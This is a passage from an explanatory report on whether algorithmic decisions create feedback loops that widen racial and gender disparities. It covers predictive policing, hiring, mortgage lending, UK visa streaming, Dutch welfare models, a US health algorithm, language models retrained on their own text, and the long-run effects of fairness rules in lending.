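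| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Of these, Black people | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Of these, Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 2 | 61 | 9 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| Southwest | 102 | 71 | 208 | 158 |

The algorithm had also picked boxes with more than twice as much reported crime. Arrests per 100 crimes were about the same in two divisions and fell from 15 to 9 in Foothill. This comparison is fair only if the patrols did not add to the recorded crimes.

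The trial found no significant racial effect, but it could have missed a substantial one. On the algorithm's days, only 6 per cent of arrests took place inside the boxes, so a change there could easily go unnoticed in the totals for a whole division. The numbers inside the boxes were also small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 per cent of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's. A rough calculation, treating each arrest as independent, gives a margin of error from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

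Isaac reanalysed the figures and concluded that PredPol had significantly increased arrests of Black people inside the boxes. His test is unreliable because he first converted the arrests into rates per 100,000 residents of each race. If a group has 6,000 members, nine arrests become a rate of 150, and the test treats them as 150 arrests. He didn't need the conversion to compare the two kinds of day, because the same people lived in the division on both. Isaac also found that arrests of Black people rose in the areas with the most recorded crime after police began using the software, but he had no comparison areas without it. His objection that the trial counted arrests of every kind is stronger, since many were for minor offences unrelated to burglary or car theft.

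Even a much larger trial of this design could not have detected a runaway loop. The trial switched between the algorithm and the analyst from day to day, but both worked from the same division's records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted those records, they would have distorted the analyst's next map too, and the two methods would still have looked alike. A test of the loop would have to assign whole areas to one method for years. The analyst was also choosing hot spots, so the trial can't show how either method compares with ordinary patrols. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

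### What real patrols add to the records

Researchers in Pittsburgh tried to avoid feedback by forecasting serious violent crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that people are likely to report such crimes whether or not police are nearby. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 24 per cent in long-standing hot spots and 34 per cent in temporary ones. Patrols that produce so few arrests are unlikely to contribute to a feedback loop through arrest data.

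Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) measured the effect of real PredPol forecasts on later records in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, police there added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes PredPol used, and so received a new set of boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes but showed them to no one. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that police were told to patrol with similar boxes that the same forecast had chosen but police never saw.

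A box shown on the officers' map had about 3 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, compared with an average of 9.3. Crime did not seem to move to the surrounding streets. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 shifts, more than the average of 0.5 for these boxes. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or that officers may hear the shots and report them. Reported incidents therefore depend partly on patrols.

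PredPol's inputs included calls about gunshots and most of the serious crimes. If the software gave them equal weight, a patrolled box would gain fewer new records than an unpatrolled one, and its forecast would fall. On these figures, the feedback in this city corrected itself. But the estimate for serious crime is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a fall of nearly six crimes per 1,000 shifts.

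Traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves, seemed to rise in patrolled boxes. PredPol didn't use these incidents in this jurisdiction, but if it had, patrols would have generated evidence for more patrols. Jabri therefore concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime.

She also found that racial disparities in arrests grew while serious crime fell. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionately. She found weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested after traffic incidents. A forecast can therefore increase a disparity through what officers do in a box, even if the box is soon removed from the map.

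### What the predictions themselves show

The simulations used public versions of PredPol's algorithm because the company did not release its predictions. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, obtained more than 7 million predictions that the company had left exposed on the internet. It examined those for 38 cities and counties and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is evidence of a disparity in real forecasts, but the disparity could come from feedback or from differences in crime, reporting or earlier policing.

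In 2023, The Markup compared predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that people later reported there, and found that very few matched. This low success rate matters to a department deciding whether the software is worth its price, but it reveals little about feedback. Low rates are expected when each prediction covers a small box for a single shift, and predictions can nearly all be wrong yet still identify the places with more recorded crime. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, fewer than one predicted box in 100 had a serious crime during a given shift, but that rate was more than five times the average for all the boxes in her data.

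### Where police use such systems in 2026

Several early users have given up place-based forecasting. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol the same year. PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

An audit by the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found serious problems with how the department used the software. According to Law360 Canada, two systems for recording how long officers spent in the predicted areas often differed widely. Officers visited most of these areas only a few times, and briefly. Time spent in the predicted areas rose by 41 per cent between 2017 and 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent. Short, rare visits are less likely to reduce crime, but they also produce fewer new records to feed a loop.

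Other departments still use such tools. Semsar and colleagues, who wrote their study as advice to Baltimore, describe predictive policing as part of current police practice there. They recommend that cities simulate a system on local data before adopting it. Most American police departments don't have to disclose what forecasting software they use, so there is no reliable national count of how many use it.

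Predictive policing still has supporters. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described its more transparent forms as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. The Baltimore simulation suggests that both methods may create feedback loops, so a city that bans the software and returns to hot-spot maps would not necessarily avoid them.

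Federal agencies also use predictions about vehicles and people. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that flags cars for stops based on their driving patterns, and a Department of Homeland Security programme that flags people based on their financial activity. Research on street patrols does not automatically apply to these systems, because they choose people to stop instead of areas to patrol.

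### Has anyone measured a runaway loop in a real city?

None of these studies has measured a runaway feedback loop. The simulations show that such a loop is possible under assumptions that are plausible for some crimes. The Los Angeles trial could not have detected one, and The Markup's data show where forecasts fell but not how patrols changed later forecasts. Jabri came closest by measuring how real patrols changed the records, but she did not follow the effect through repeated rounds of forecasting. For the serious crimes she studied, patrols reduced the number of recorded crimes, whereas a runaway loop would require them to increase it.

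A feedback loop is most plausible for offences that police record mainly when they look for them. Isaac cites a study of New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. Most of these arrests were in predominantly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. No algorithm was involved, but the roughly twentyfold rise shows how much police decisions can change a city's records of an offence. A forecasting system trained on those arrests would have treated the rise as an increase in crime and recommended more patrols in the same neighbourhoods. To show that this happened in a real department, researchers would need its forecasts, patrol logs and crime records over several years, along with a measure of crime that did not depend on the patrols.

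## What is known of such loops in hiring, lending, welfare, immigration and health?

Researchers also usually lack some of the evidence needed to show a feedback loop in the best-known cases outside policing. The table lists the cases with the strongest evidence first. None of the cases is a loop measured in a system that was making real decisions about people.

| System | How decisions could return to the data | Was it retrained? | Evidence of a loop |
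|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on its own writing | Its output becomes training text | Yes, up to five times | Measured in a laboratory, for gender |
| CV screening at an American company | The company learns only about people it interviews | Yes, but on old applications | Mechanism tested, growth not shown |
| American mortgage lending | Refused applicants have thinner credit files | This loop doesn't need retraining | Mechanism documented, effect unmeasured |
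| British visa-sorting tool | Enforcement results change later scores | No, but officials updated it every quarter | Mechanism partly documented |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | Checks determine which errors officials find | Described as self-learning | Plausible, effect unmeasured |
| Rotterdam welfare-fraud model | Past investigations supply the labels | Unclear | Plausible, effect unmeasured |
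| American healthcare algorithm | Past spending stands in for need | Unclear | Inherited disparity only |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Past hires supply the labels | No evidence that it was | Asserted |

### Hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Its recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their CVs alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

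Li and colleagues built two models to choose whom to interview. Each estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. Both models started from the interviews of 2016 and 2017. They then worked through the applications of the next 16 months in batches of 100, and the researchers retrained them after each batch. The first model chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

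score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × how unusual the applicant is compared with the training data

The bonus shrinks as the model gets data on more applicants of the same kind. It serves the same purpose as the margin of error that Lee and colleagues would add to a lender's estimates.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
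| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. Their share of the people chosen by the model that learned only from past interviews was less than a third of that. Both models were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, and the model with the bonus also chose more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. Its success rate was slightly lower than the other model's over the whole period, but the two were about equal by the end.

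The last column contains estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues made these estimates by giving more weight to the results of interviewed applicants who resembled the models' choices. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted strengths that the data didn't record, but recruiters seem to have had little such knowledge. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. A remaining weakness is that "quality" here means the company's own decision to hire, so any bias among its interviewers would be counted as a difference in applicants' quality.

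The study's 4.2 per cent figure is good evidence of what happens when a model learns from past hiring, but it doesn't establish a feedback loop, because the interviews of 2016 and 2017 could have produced it on their own. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned anything new during the 16 months. The test was also weaker than live use would have been. If a model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five.

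A simulation came closer to testing the loop by altering the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The model with the exploration bonus adjusted quickly. The other model took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews, but the missing labels only delayed the correction. A bank that stops lending in a neighbourhood altogether, by contrast, may never discover its mistake. In simulations where applicants became weaker, the model with the bonus sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it chose, so exploration gives a group a chance to prove itself but doesn't guarantee it a share of interviews.

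The models in the main comparison were given each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender. When the exploring model lacked that information, the Black or Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which was still higher than the share among the recruiters' choices. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. Because many applicants were Asian, including ethnicity had lowered Asian applicants' exploration bonuses. Hiding it gave more weight to their less common education and work histories.

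Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which required the selections of the model without the bonus to match the racial make-up of the applicants. Only about 10 per cent of the people it selected would have been hired, no better than for the recruiters' choices. They think this was because the model had to fill each group's places in every batch, whether or not strong candidates from that group had applied.

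The better-known hiring example is Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, cites a Reuters report that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. She argues that tools like Amazon's create runaway feedback loops, in which a model favours groups that already do well at a company, the people it selects succeed partly because the workplace suits them, and their success becomes training data for the next model.

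The penalties on women's CVs show only that Amazon's tool had learned a bias from its data. A feedback loop is possible, but it would have required Amazon to hire people on the tool's advice and then train the tool on how they performed. Gebru gives no evidence that this happened.

### Lending

Refused mortgages leave no repayment records, so Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit records of 50 million Americans to check whether refused applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. They also used these records to study mortgages made just before regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities, when banks lend more freely. These loans show how well applicants who would usually be narrowly refused repay.

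A widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less accurately for minority or low-income applicants than for others. Fitting a separate model to each group hardly helped, because the problem was mainly in the data. Many of these applicants had thin credit files, with few loans or only a few years of history. Differences in the files' contents explained about half of the accuracy gap.

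An imprecise score can hurt a good applicant even if it is right on average. Suppose the average applicant has an 85 per cent chance of repaying, the lender requires 90 per cent, and one woman, judged on her file alone, has a 95 per cent chance. If her file is detailed, the lender might move 80 per cent of the way from the average to that figure, estimate her chance at 93 per cent and approve the loan. If the file has little in it and the lender moves only 40 per cent of the way, the estimate is 89 per cent and she is refused. If the average applicant were above the requirement, an imprecise score would instead help weak applicants get loans.

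Blattner and Nelson estimate that the gap in mortgage approval rates would shrink by about half if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had refused even though lending to them made economic sense.

They also suggest that the problem can perpetuate itself, which they call "credit score hysteresis", because people who can't get credit now have less in their files later. They estimate how imprecise the scores are, which is one link in this loop, but not how strongly one refusal leads to the next. The loop doesn't require retraining, since a scoring formula that never changed would still give imprecise scores to people with thin files. But unlike in the earlier example of a single bank, people can escape this loop, because credit bureaus collect records from many lenders.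 Someone who is refused a mortgage can still build up a file by repaying a car loan.

### Visas

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a program called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green according to risk. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), by the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration at the time, describes the tool as a database that gave each application points for the applicant's nationality and for other facts such as age, occupation and travel history. The tool used nationality openly, so it didn't need a stand-in for it. It also didn't learn a formula from data as a trained model does.

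The rating affected how officials worked. At the Croydon office, managers expected a trained official to decide 54 green visitor applications a day but only 22.5 red ones. An official needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without further checks or adverse information to support the refusal. Officials granted 99.5 per cent of green visitor applications from Africa and 55 per cent of red ones. Bolt was satisfied that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, but he was less sure that they considered every green one on its merits.

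Documents show that enforcement data fed back into the scores. The tool used data on immigration offences and other "harm" that enforcement teams had linked to each group of applicants over the previous 12 months, and the Home Office updated these data every quarter. Internal guidance also listed previous refusals and the share of visas granted among the "building blocks" of the process, but the list doesn't show how much either affected an applicant's score.

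The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court. According to its own barristers' account, Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the charity argued that using nationality was direct racial discrimination. It also alleged a feedback loop in which applicants of "suspect" nationalities were refused more often and the refusals then justified keeping those nationalities under suspicion. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes the charity as blaming biased enforcement statistics as well as visa statistics.

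The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020 while it redesigned the process. This happened before the judicial review, so no court decided whether the loop existed (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020).

The grant rates can't settle the question either. Red applications may have been weaker, officials may have found more faults because they looked harder, or both. The direction of any loop would also depend on what the tool counted. If it counted refusals, extra scrutiny of a nationality would tend to raise that nationality's score. If it counted offences by people already admitted, refusing more applicants could lower the score, because fewer people of that nationality would be in the country to offend.

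The Home Office now uses a different system to route applications. According to *An inspection of overstayers*, a report by the same inspectorate (ICIBI), the department maintains that the new system sorts applications by complexity and doesn't make decisions. The inspectors also saw evidence that officials had changed risk profiles in response to what they regarded as visa abuse. People can create a feedback loop by rewriting rules in light of past decisions, even if the system itself is never trained. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC, a tool that recommends actions in immigration cases, has never been trained. This would rule out feedback through retraining, but not through changes that officials make to the rules.

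### Welfare in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. It used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator in the model.

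These findings show that the model treated people differently by nationality and that its results could have influenced its later scores, but not how much the scores changed as a result. The wrongful accusations also had causes outside the model, including strict rules under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake.

Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations until 2021. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, which came from past investigations. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Because language can be a proxy for ethnic background, this is evidence of a possible ethnic disparity. But the evidence comes from one version of the model, so it can't show whether the disparity grew.

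Whether such a system creates a loop depends on how it treats claims that nobody checked. If it counts them all as correct, it will send officials back to the group they already check most, much as patrols based on crime counts return to the same streets. A model that learns only from checked claims avoids this error, but it can still go wrong if officials chose which claims to check differently for each group, for example by checking one group only after a tip-off.

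### Health

Some American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

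This is a large disparity from an algorithm that didn't use race, but it isn't by itself a feedback loop. The disparity came from past spending, and the algorithm would have had the same effect even if the hospitals had used it only once.

The algorithm could have created a feedback loop if the extra help changed patients' later spending and the developers retrained it on the new figures. If the help led to more appointments and tests, the patients who received it would have looked even needier the next year, and those left out would have fallen further behind. But if the help prevented expensive emergencies, as such programmes aim to do, the chosen patients would have cost less, their scores would have fallen, and the loop would have worked against the original disparity.

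### Models trained on other models' output

Developers increasingly train language models on text that includes other models' writing, because so much of it is now on the web. A model's output thus becomes training data directly, without anyone first having to be hired, refused or arrested.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether training language models on model-written text increases gender bias. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies of workers in 28 professions. They then gave it the opening of each biography, let it write the rest, and trained it on the results. About half of each new text was the model's own. They repeated this for five rounds, generating new text each time. In a second method, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written ones. They also tried both methods with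 a fresh copy of the model in each round, so that only the text carried over from one round to the next.

After each round, the model read real biographies and chose one of two professions, such as nurse or physician, for each person. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
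|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Completed biographies, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies, fresh model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies, fresh model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

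The gap was larger with synthetic text than with human text in every round, which is good evidence that the synthetic text widened it. The evidence that the gap keeps growing is weaker. In the third row, it jumped in the first round and was almost the same size in the fifth. The figures have no margins of error, and some change by four points from one round to the next.

In the fourth row, the gap returned almost to where it started, but this may have happened because the model got worse for everyone. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 25 per cent over the same rounds, which is about what guessing would achieve on the test's four-option questions.

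For some professions the change was large. In the second row's experiment, the model at first recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds the difference was 43 points. This may be because models trained on their own output tend to lose rare cases, and only about one in eleven nurses in the test data was a man. In the same experiment, one measure of gender stereotyping doubled, but another, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version, fell from 58 to 56 per cent.

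Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of loop in image recognition in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. They ran hundreds of experiments in which they trained image generators and classifiers together over several generations. Their explanation of how bias between subgroups changes is a conjecture.

The language experiment measured only gender bias in one small model. Racial bias might not grow in the same way, and much larger models might behave differently. Developers can also add human writing to the training data. Earlier research cited by Proskurina and colleagues found that enough human data can prevent or reduce the general decline in quality. If the same is true of bias, human text would do for a language model what residents' reports do for the police urn, by supplying evidence that the system didn't produce itself.

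## Does making every decision fair end the disparity?

Developers can require every round of decisions to meet a fairness rule, instead of correcting what the system learns as the urn filter and the exploration bonus do. Two rules are common. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, means approving the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity, or equal true-positive rates, means that among people who would repay, the same share of each group is approved.

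Suppose a bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. It earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on average when it lends to people with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. A tenth of its applicants belong to group B and the rest to group A.

| Chance of repaying | Per 100 applicants in group A | Per 100 applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 30 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 |
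| 40% | 0 | 40 |

The next table shows what the bank does if it only maximises profit, and what it does if it must also obey one of the rules.

| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Approved among those who would repay, A | Same, B | Profit per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 75% | 42% | 330 |
| Equal selection rates | 70% | 70% | 75% | 81% | 295 |
| Equal true-positive rates | 70% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 315 |

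Under either rule, the bank doesn't change its lending to group A and lends more to group B, because B is small and the extra loans cost less than turning away profitable borrowers from A. The bank can't satisfy both rules with these approvals, because equal selection rates require approving 70 of every 100 applicants in group B, while equal true-positive rates require approving 60.

### When more loans leave a group worse off

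A loan also changes the borrower. In a model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on her credit score and one who defaults loses 150. The score of a refused applicant stays the same. If p is the chance of repaying, a loan changes the score on average by

75p − 150(1 − p)

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if p, their chance of repaying, is above two thirds. In the example, a loan raises the score by an average of 52.5 points for someone with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 7.5 points for someone with a 70 per cent chance, but lowers it by an average of 60 points for someone with a 40 per cent chance. The change in each group's average score is the sum of these changes over everyone in the group the bank approves, divided by the size of the whole group.

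| Rule | Group A | Group B | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +36.75 | +15.75 | +21 |
| Equal selection rates | +36.75 | +12 | +24.75 |
| Equal true-positive rates | +36.75 | +18 | +18.75 |

The gap widens in all three cases. Equal true-positive rates are best for group B, but group A's lead still grows because more of its members borrow and they repay more often. Equal selection rates leave B worse off than if the bank had ignored fairness, because ten of every 70 loans go to people who will probably default.

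What happens to group B depends on how far down the list the bank goes:

| Share of group B approved | 30% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in its average score | +15.75 | +18 | +12 | 0 | −6 |

Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the relationship between a group's approval rate and the change in its average score. Group B's average score rises if the bank approves less than 90 per cent of the group, stays the same at 90 per cent, and falls above that. If 95 per cent of group A had a 90 per cent chance of repaying, the bank would approve all of that 95 per cent. Equal approval rates would then require it to approve 95 per cent of B, which would lower B's average score by 3 points.

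"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves conditions under which a lending policy does or does not lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score. A bank that maximises profit never lowers it if the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than a borrower needs to keep the same expected score. This is usually realistic, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Requiring the bank to approve both groups at the same rate lowers the disadvantaged group's average score if approving that group at the rate the bank would choose for the other group would lower it, and if the disadvantaged group is small enough that the bank equalises the rates mainly by lending more to it.

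Requiring equal true-positive rates can cause a decline for similar reasons, and can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose half of that group's members have a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. Without this rule, a profit-maximising bank approves 95 per cent of those who would repay, compared with 75 per cent in group A. To equalise the rates, it may refuse some applicants from the disadvantaged group who are likely to repay. Neither rule is better in every case.

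Both rules look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness. A profit-maximising bank then lends it too little, so there is more room for extra loans to help. This matters for the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied, although the problem there was that scores were imprecise, not necessarily too low.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal true-positive rates and profit maximisation had about the same effect on these borrowers, and neither lowered their average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it. So whether a fairness rule harms the people it is meant to help can depend on the bank's profit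 margin, which is not part of the rule.

They propose instead that the bank choose the approval rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 60 per cent of group B and lose 15 units of profit. But it would have to know how loans affect people, which is harder to learn than whether they repay.

### The same rules over many rounds

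Liu and colleagues followed a single round of loans, while D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated the lending problem over 100 rounds. Srinivasan (2020), one of the Google researchers, reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that a lender that equalised true-positive rates sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender would. The group's scores fell, and the gap ended up wider than under profit maximisation. In the example above, the same rule approved only borrowers whom loans help, but in this simulation it also approved borrowers whom loans don't help.

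The disadvantaged group also received many more loans, so whether it was better off depends on how one weighs access to credit against credit scores. A family that defaulted on a car loan after two years has a lower score, but it had the use of a car during that time.

The simulation also showed that true-positive rates can be equal in every round but unequal overall. Suppose that in its first year a bank approves 50 per cent of the people in each group who would repay, and in its second year it approves 80 per cent.

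| | Would repay, year 1 | Would repay, year 2 | Approved in total | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 300 | 290 of 400 | 72.5% |
| Group B | 300 | 100 | 230 of 400 | 57.5% |

The bank treated the groups equally each year, but most of B's good applicants came in the year it was strict. A regulator who checked each year separately would find nothing wrong.

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of this research, concludes that rules imposed on a single round often fail to secure long-term fairness and may even amplify discrimination. One reason, according to De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), is that a one-time correction leaves the feedback in place, so the disparity can return. This applies beyond lending. Instead of enforcing fairness at every step, they recommend giving a system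 a goal that covers a whole period and letting it trade fairness against other aims during that period.

Some developers equalise predictions instead of decisions, by removing from the model whatever distinguishes the groups. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, tested this on models of student learning, using three real data sets. The groups were not racial; in one data set, for example, they were pupils at stronger and weaker schools. After the change, the models predicted almost no gap between groups whose actual results differed.

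Making predictions equal across groups can hurt the group that is behind. Suppose one group answers 50 per cent of exercises correctly and the other 70 per cent, and tutoring software offers help to pupils with a predicted score below 55 per cent. If the software instead predicts 60 per cent for everyone, the first group loses its help and the real gap may grow.

Hounzinhin and colleagues also warn about levelling down, which narrows a gap by lowering the average of at least one group. If the bank in the example stopped lending to group A while approving 60 per cent of group B, the gap would shrink by 18 points. But group A would miss out on a gain of 36.75 points, and group B would gain nothing extra.

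### Lending as an investment

The bank would expect to lose money by lending to the 30 group B applicants with a 70 per cent chance of repaying, but a loan would raise their scores on average. Jabbari and Wang (2026) call such people investment candidates in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They measure unfairness by the gap between the groups' average scores, and the price of fairness by the share of profit the lender gives up to keep that gap within a limit.

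In a single round, that price can be close to 100 per cent, even if the groups start out almost identical. Jabbari and Wang prove that over many rounds it can be close to zero if the bank follows a simple policy of lending to people in both groups whose scores a loan would raise on average. The bank loses money on some of these borrowers at first, but as their scores rise, the later profits outweigh the early losses.

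In the example, this policy would widen the gap by 21 points in the first round, since A would gain 39 points and B 18. The gap can close later because credit scores have a maximum, so B's borrowers can catch up once A's borrowers reach it.

But the policy never lends to people whom a loan would probably harm, which excludes 40 of every 100 applicants in group B and none in group A. Suppose people with repayment chances of 90, 70 and 40 per cent have scores of 750, 650 and 550. The gap between the groups' average scores starts at 80 points. Even if every borrower eventually reached 850, the excluded applicants would stay at 550, so group A would average 850 and group B 730, and the gap would grow to 120. The gap disappears only if a loan would probably harm few people, or similar numbers in both groups.

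Jabbari and Wang's two main theorems rely on strong assumptions to deal with this and other difficulties. The first guarantees only that the gap shrinks, and it requires that the chosen borrowers almost never default. With the profits and losses in the example, such borrowers would already be profitable, so there would be nobody left to invest in. The second makes the gap as small as one likes, but it assumes that a loan raises the average score of people at every level and that each person gets many loans between score updates. If a success adds 2 points and a failure subtracts 1, a plan for 100 rounds needs about 70 loans per person in each round.

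Their simulation is more encouraging than these conditions suggest. Among a million simulated people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than any of three alternatives, including maximising immediate profit, even though the simulation broke one of the first theorem's assumptions.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) found that a lender can gain from a fairer policy after one round. For example, an applicant with a 79 per cent chance of repaying might fall just below the lender's cutoff, and the lender would expect to lose 0.05 units on her first loan. But if she repays and her chance of repaying again rises to 90 per cent, her next loan will earn 0.5 units on average. The prospect of that second loan is worth about 0.4 units at the start, because she has to repay the first loan to get it. If she defaults, the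 lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Over both rounds, the lender therefore expects to gain about 0.35 units by approving her.

The same calculation limits how far the bank should go. If someone has a 70 per cent chance of repaying, the bank expects to lose 0.5 units on the first loan, and the prospect of a second loan at 90 per cent is worth only 0.35. Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies only on the second round, after scores have changed, so their results leave out the cost of the first round.

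They also ran simulations with the 2003 credit scores, and the results depended on the kind of fairness. One version aimed to reduce refusals in the group that was refused more, without reducing loans to the other group. The lender made the most immediate profit when it required a score of about 655 from Black applicants. In the main setting, where repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score, lowering this threshold to about 580 reduced the lender's losses in the next round, and it refused fewer Black applicants. Another version aimed to equalise refusals between the groups. The lender then also refused more white applicants, who were the majority, and its losses were smallest when it ignored fairness.

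A lender can also gain without its borrowers gaining. In one simulation, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score and defaulting took away 150 points. When the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell. But the lender's decisions became more accurate, because many of the new borrowers had defaulted and it was now right to refuse them.

Valdrighi and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2026), who propose loss functions with which repeated retraining can reduce unfairness. A loss function is the measure of error that training minimises, so this approach changes what the model learns to do instead of freezing the model or correcting its data.

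### What the models assume about people

| Study | How people respond | Rounds | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Repaying adds 75 points, defaulting takes away 150, refusal has no effect | 1 | Real scores and repayment rates, assumed responses |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Repaying raises the score, defaulting lowers it | 100 | Simulated loans and responses |
| Jabbari and Wang | Success raises the score, failure lowers it, refusal has no effect | 100 | Invented scores; real scores only in a one-round test |
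| Valdrighi and colleagues | Repaying adds 37.5 to 150 points in the main tests, defaulting takes away 150, refusal takes away 50 | 1 | Real scores and repayment rates, assumed responses |

None of these studies observed what happened to real borrowers after a lender changed its policy. The real data describe people before the first loan, and everything after that is simulated. The results are therefore better evidence of what could happen than of how often it does.

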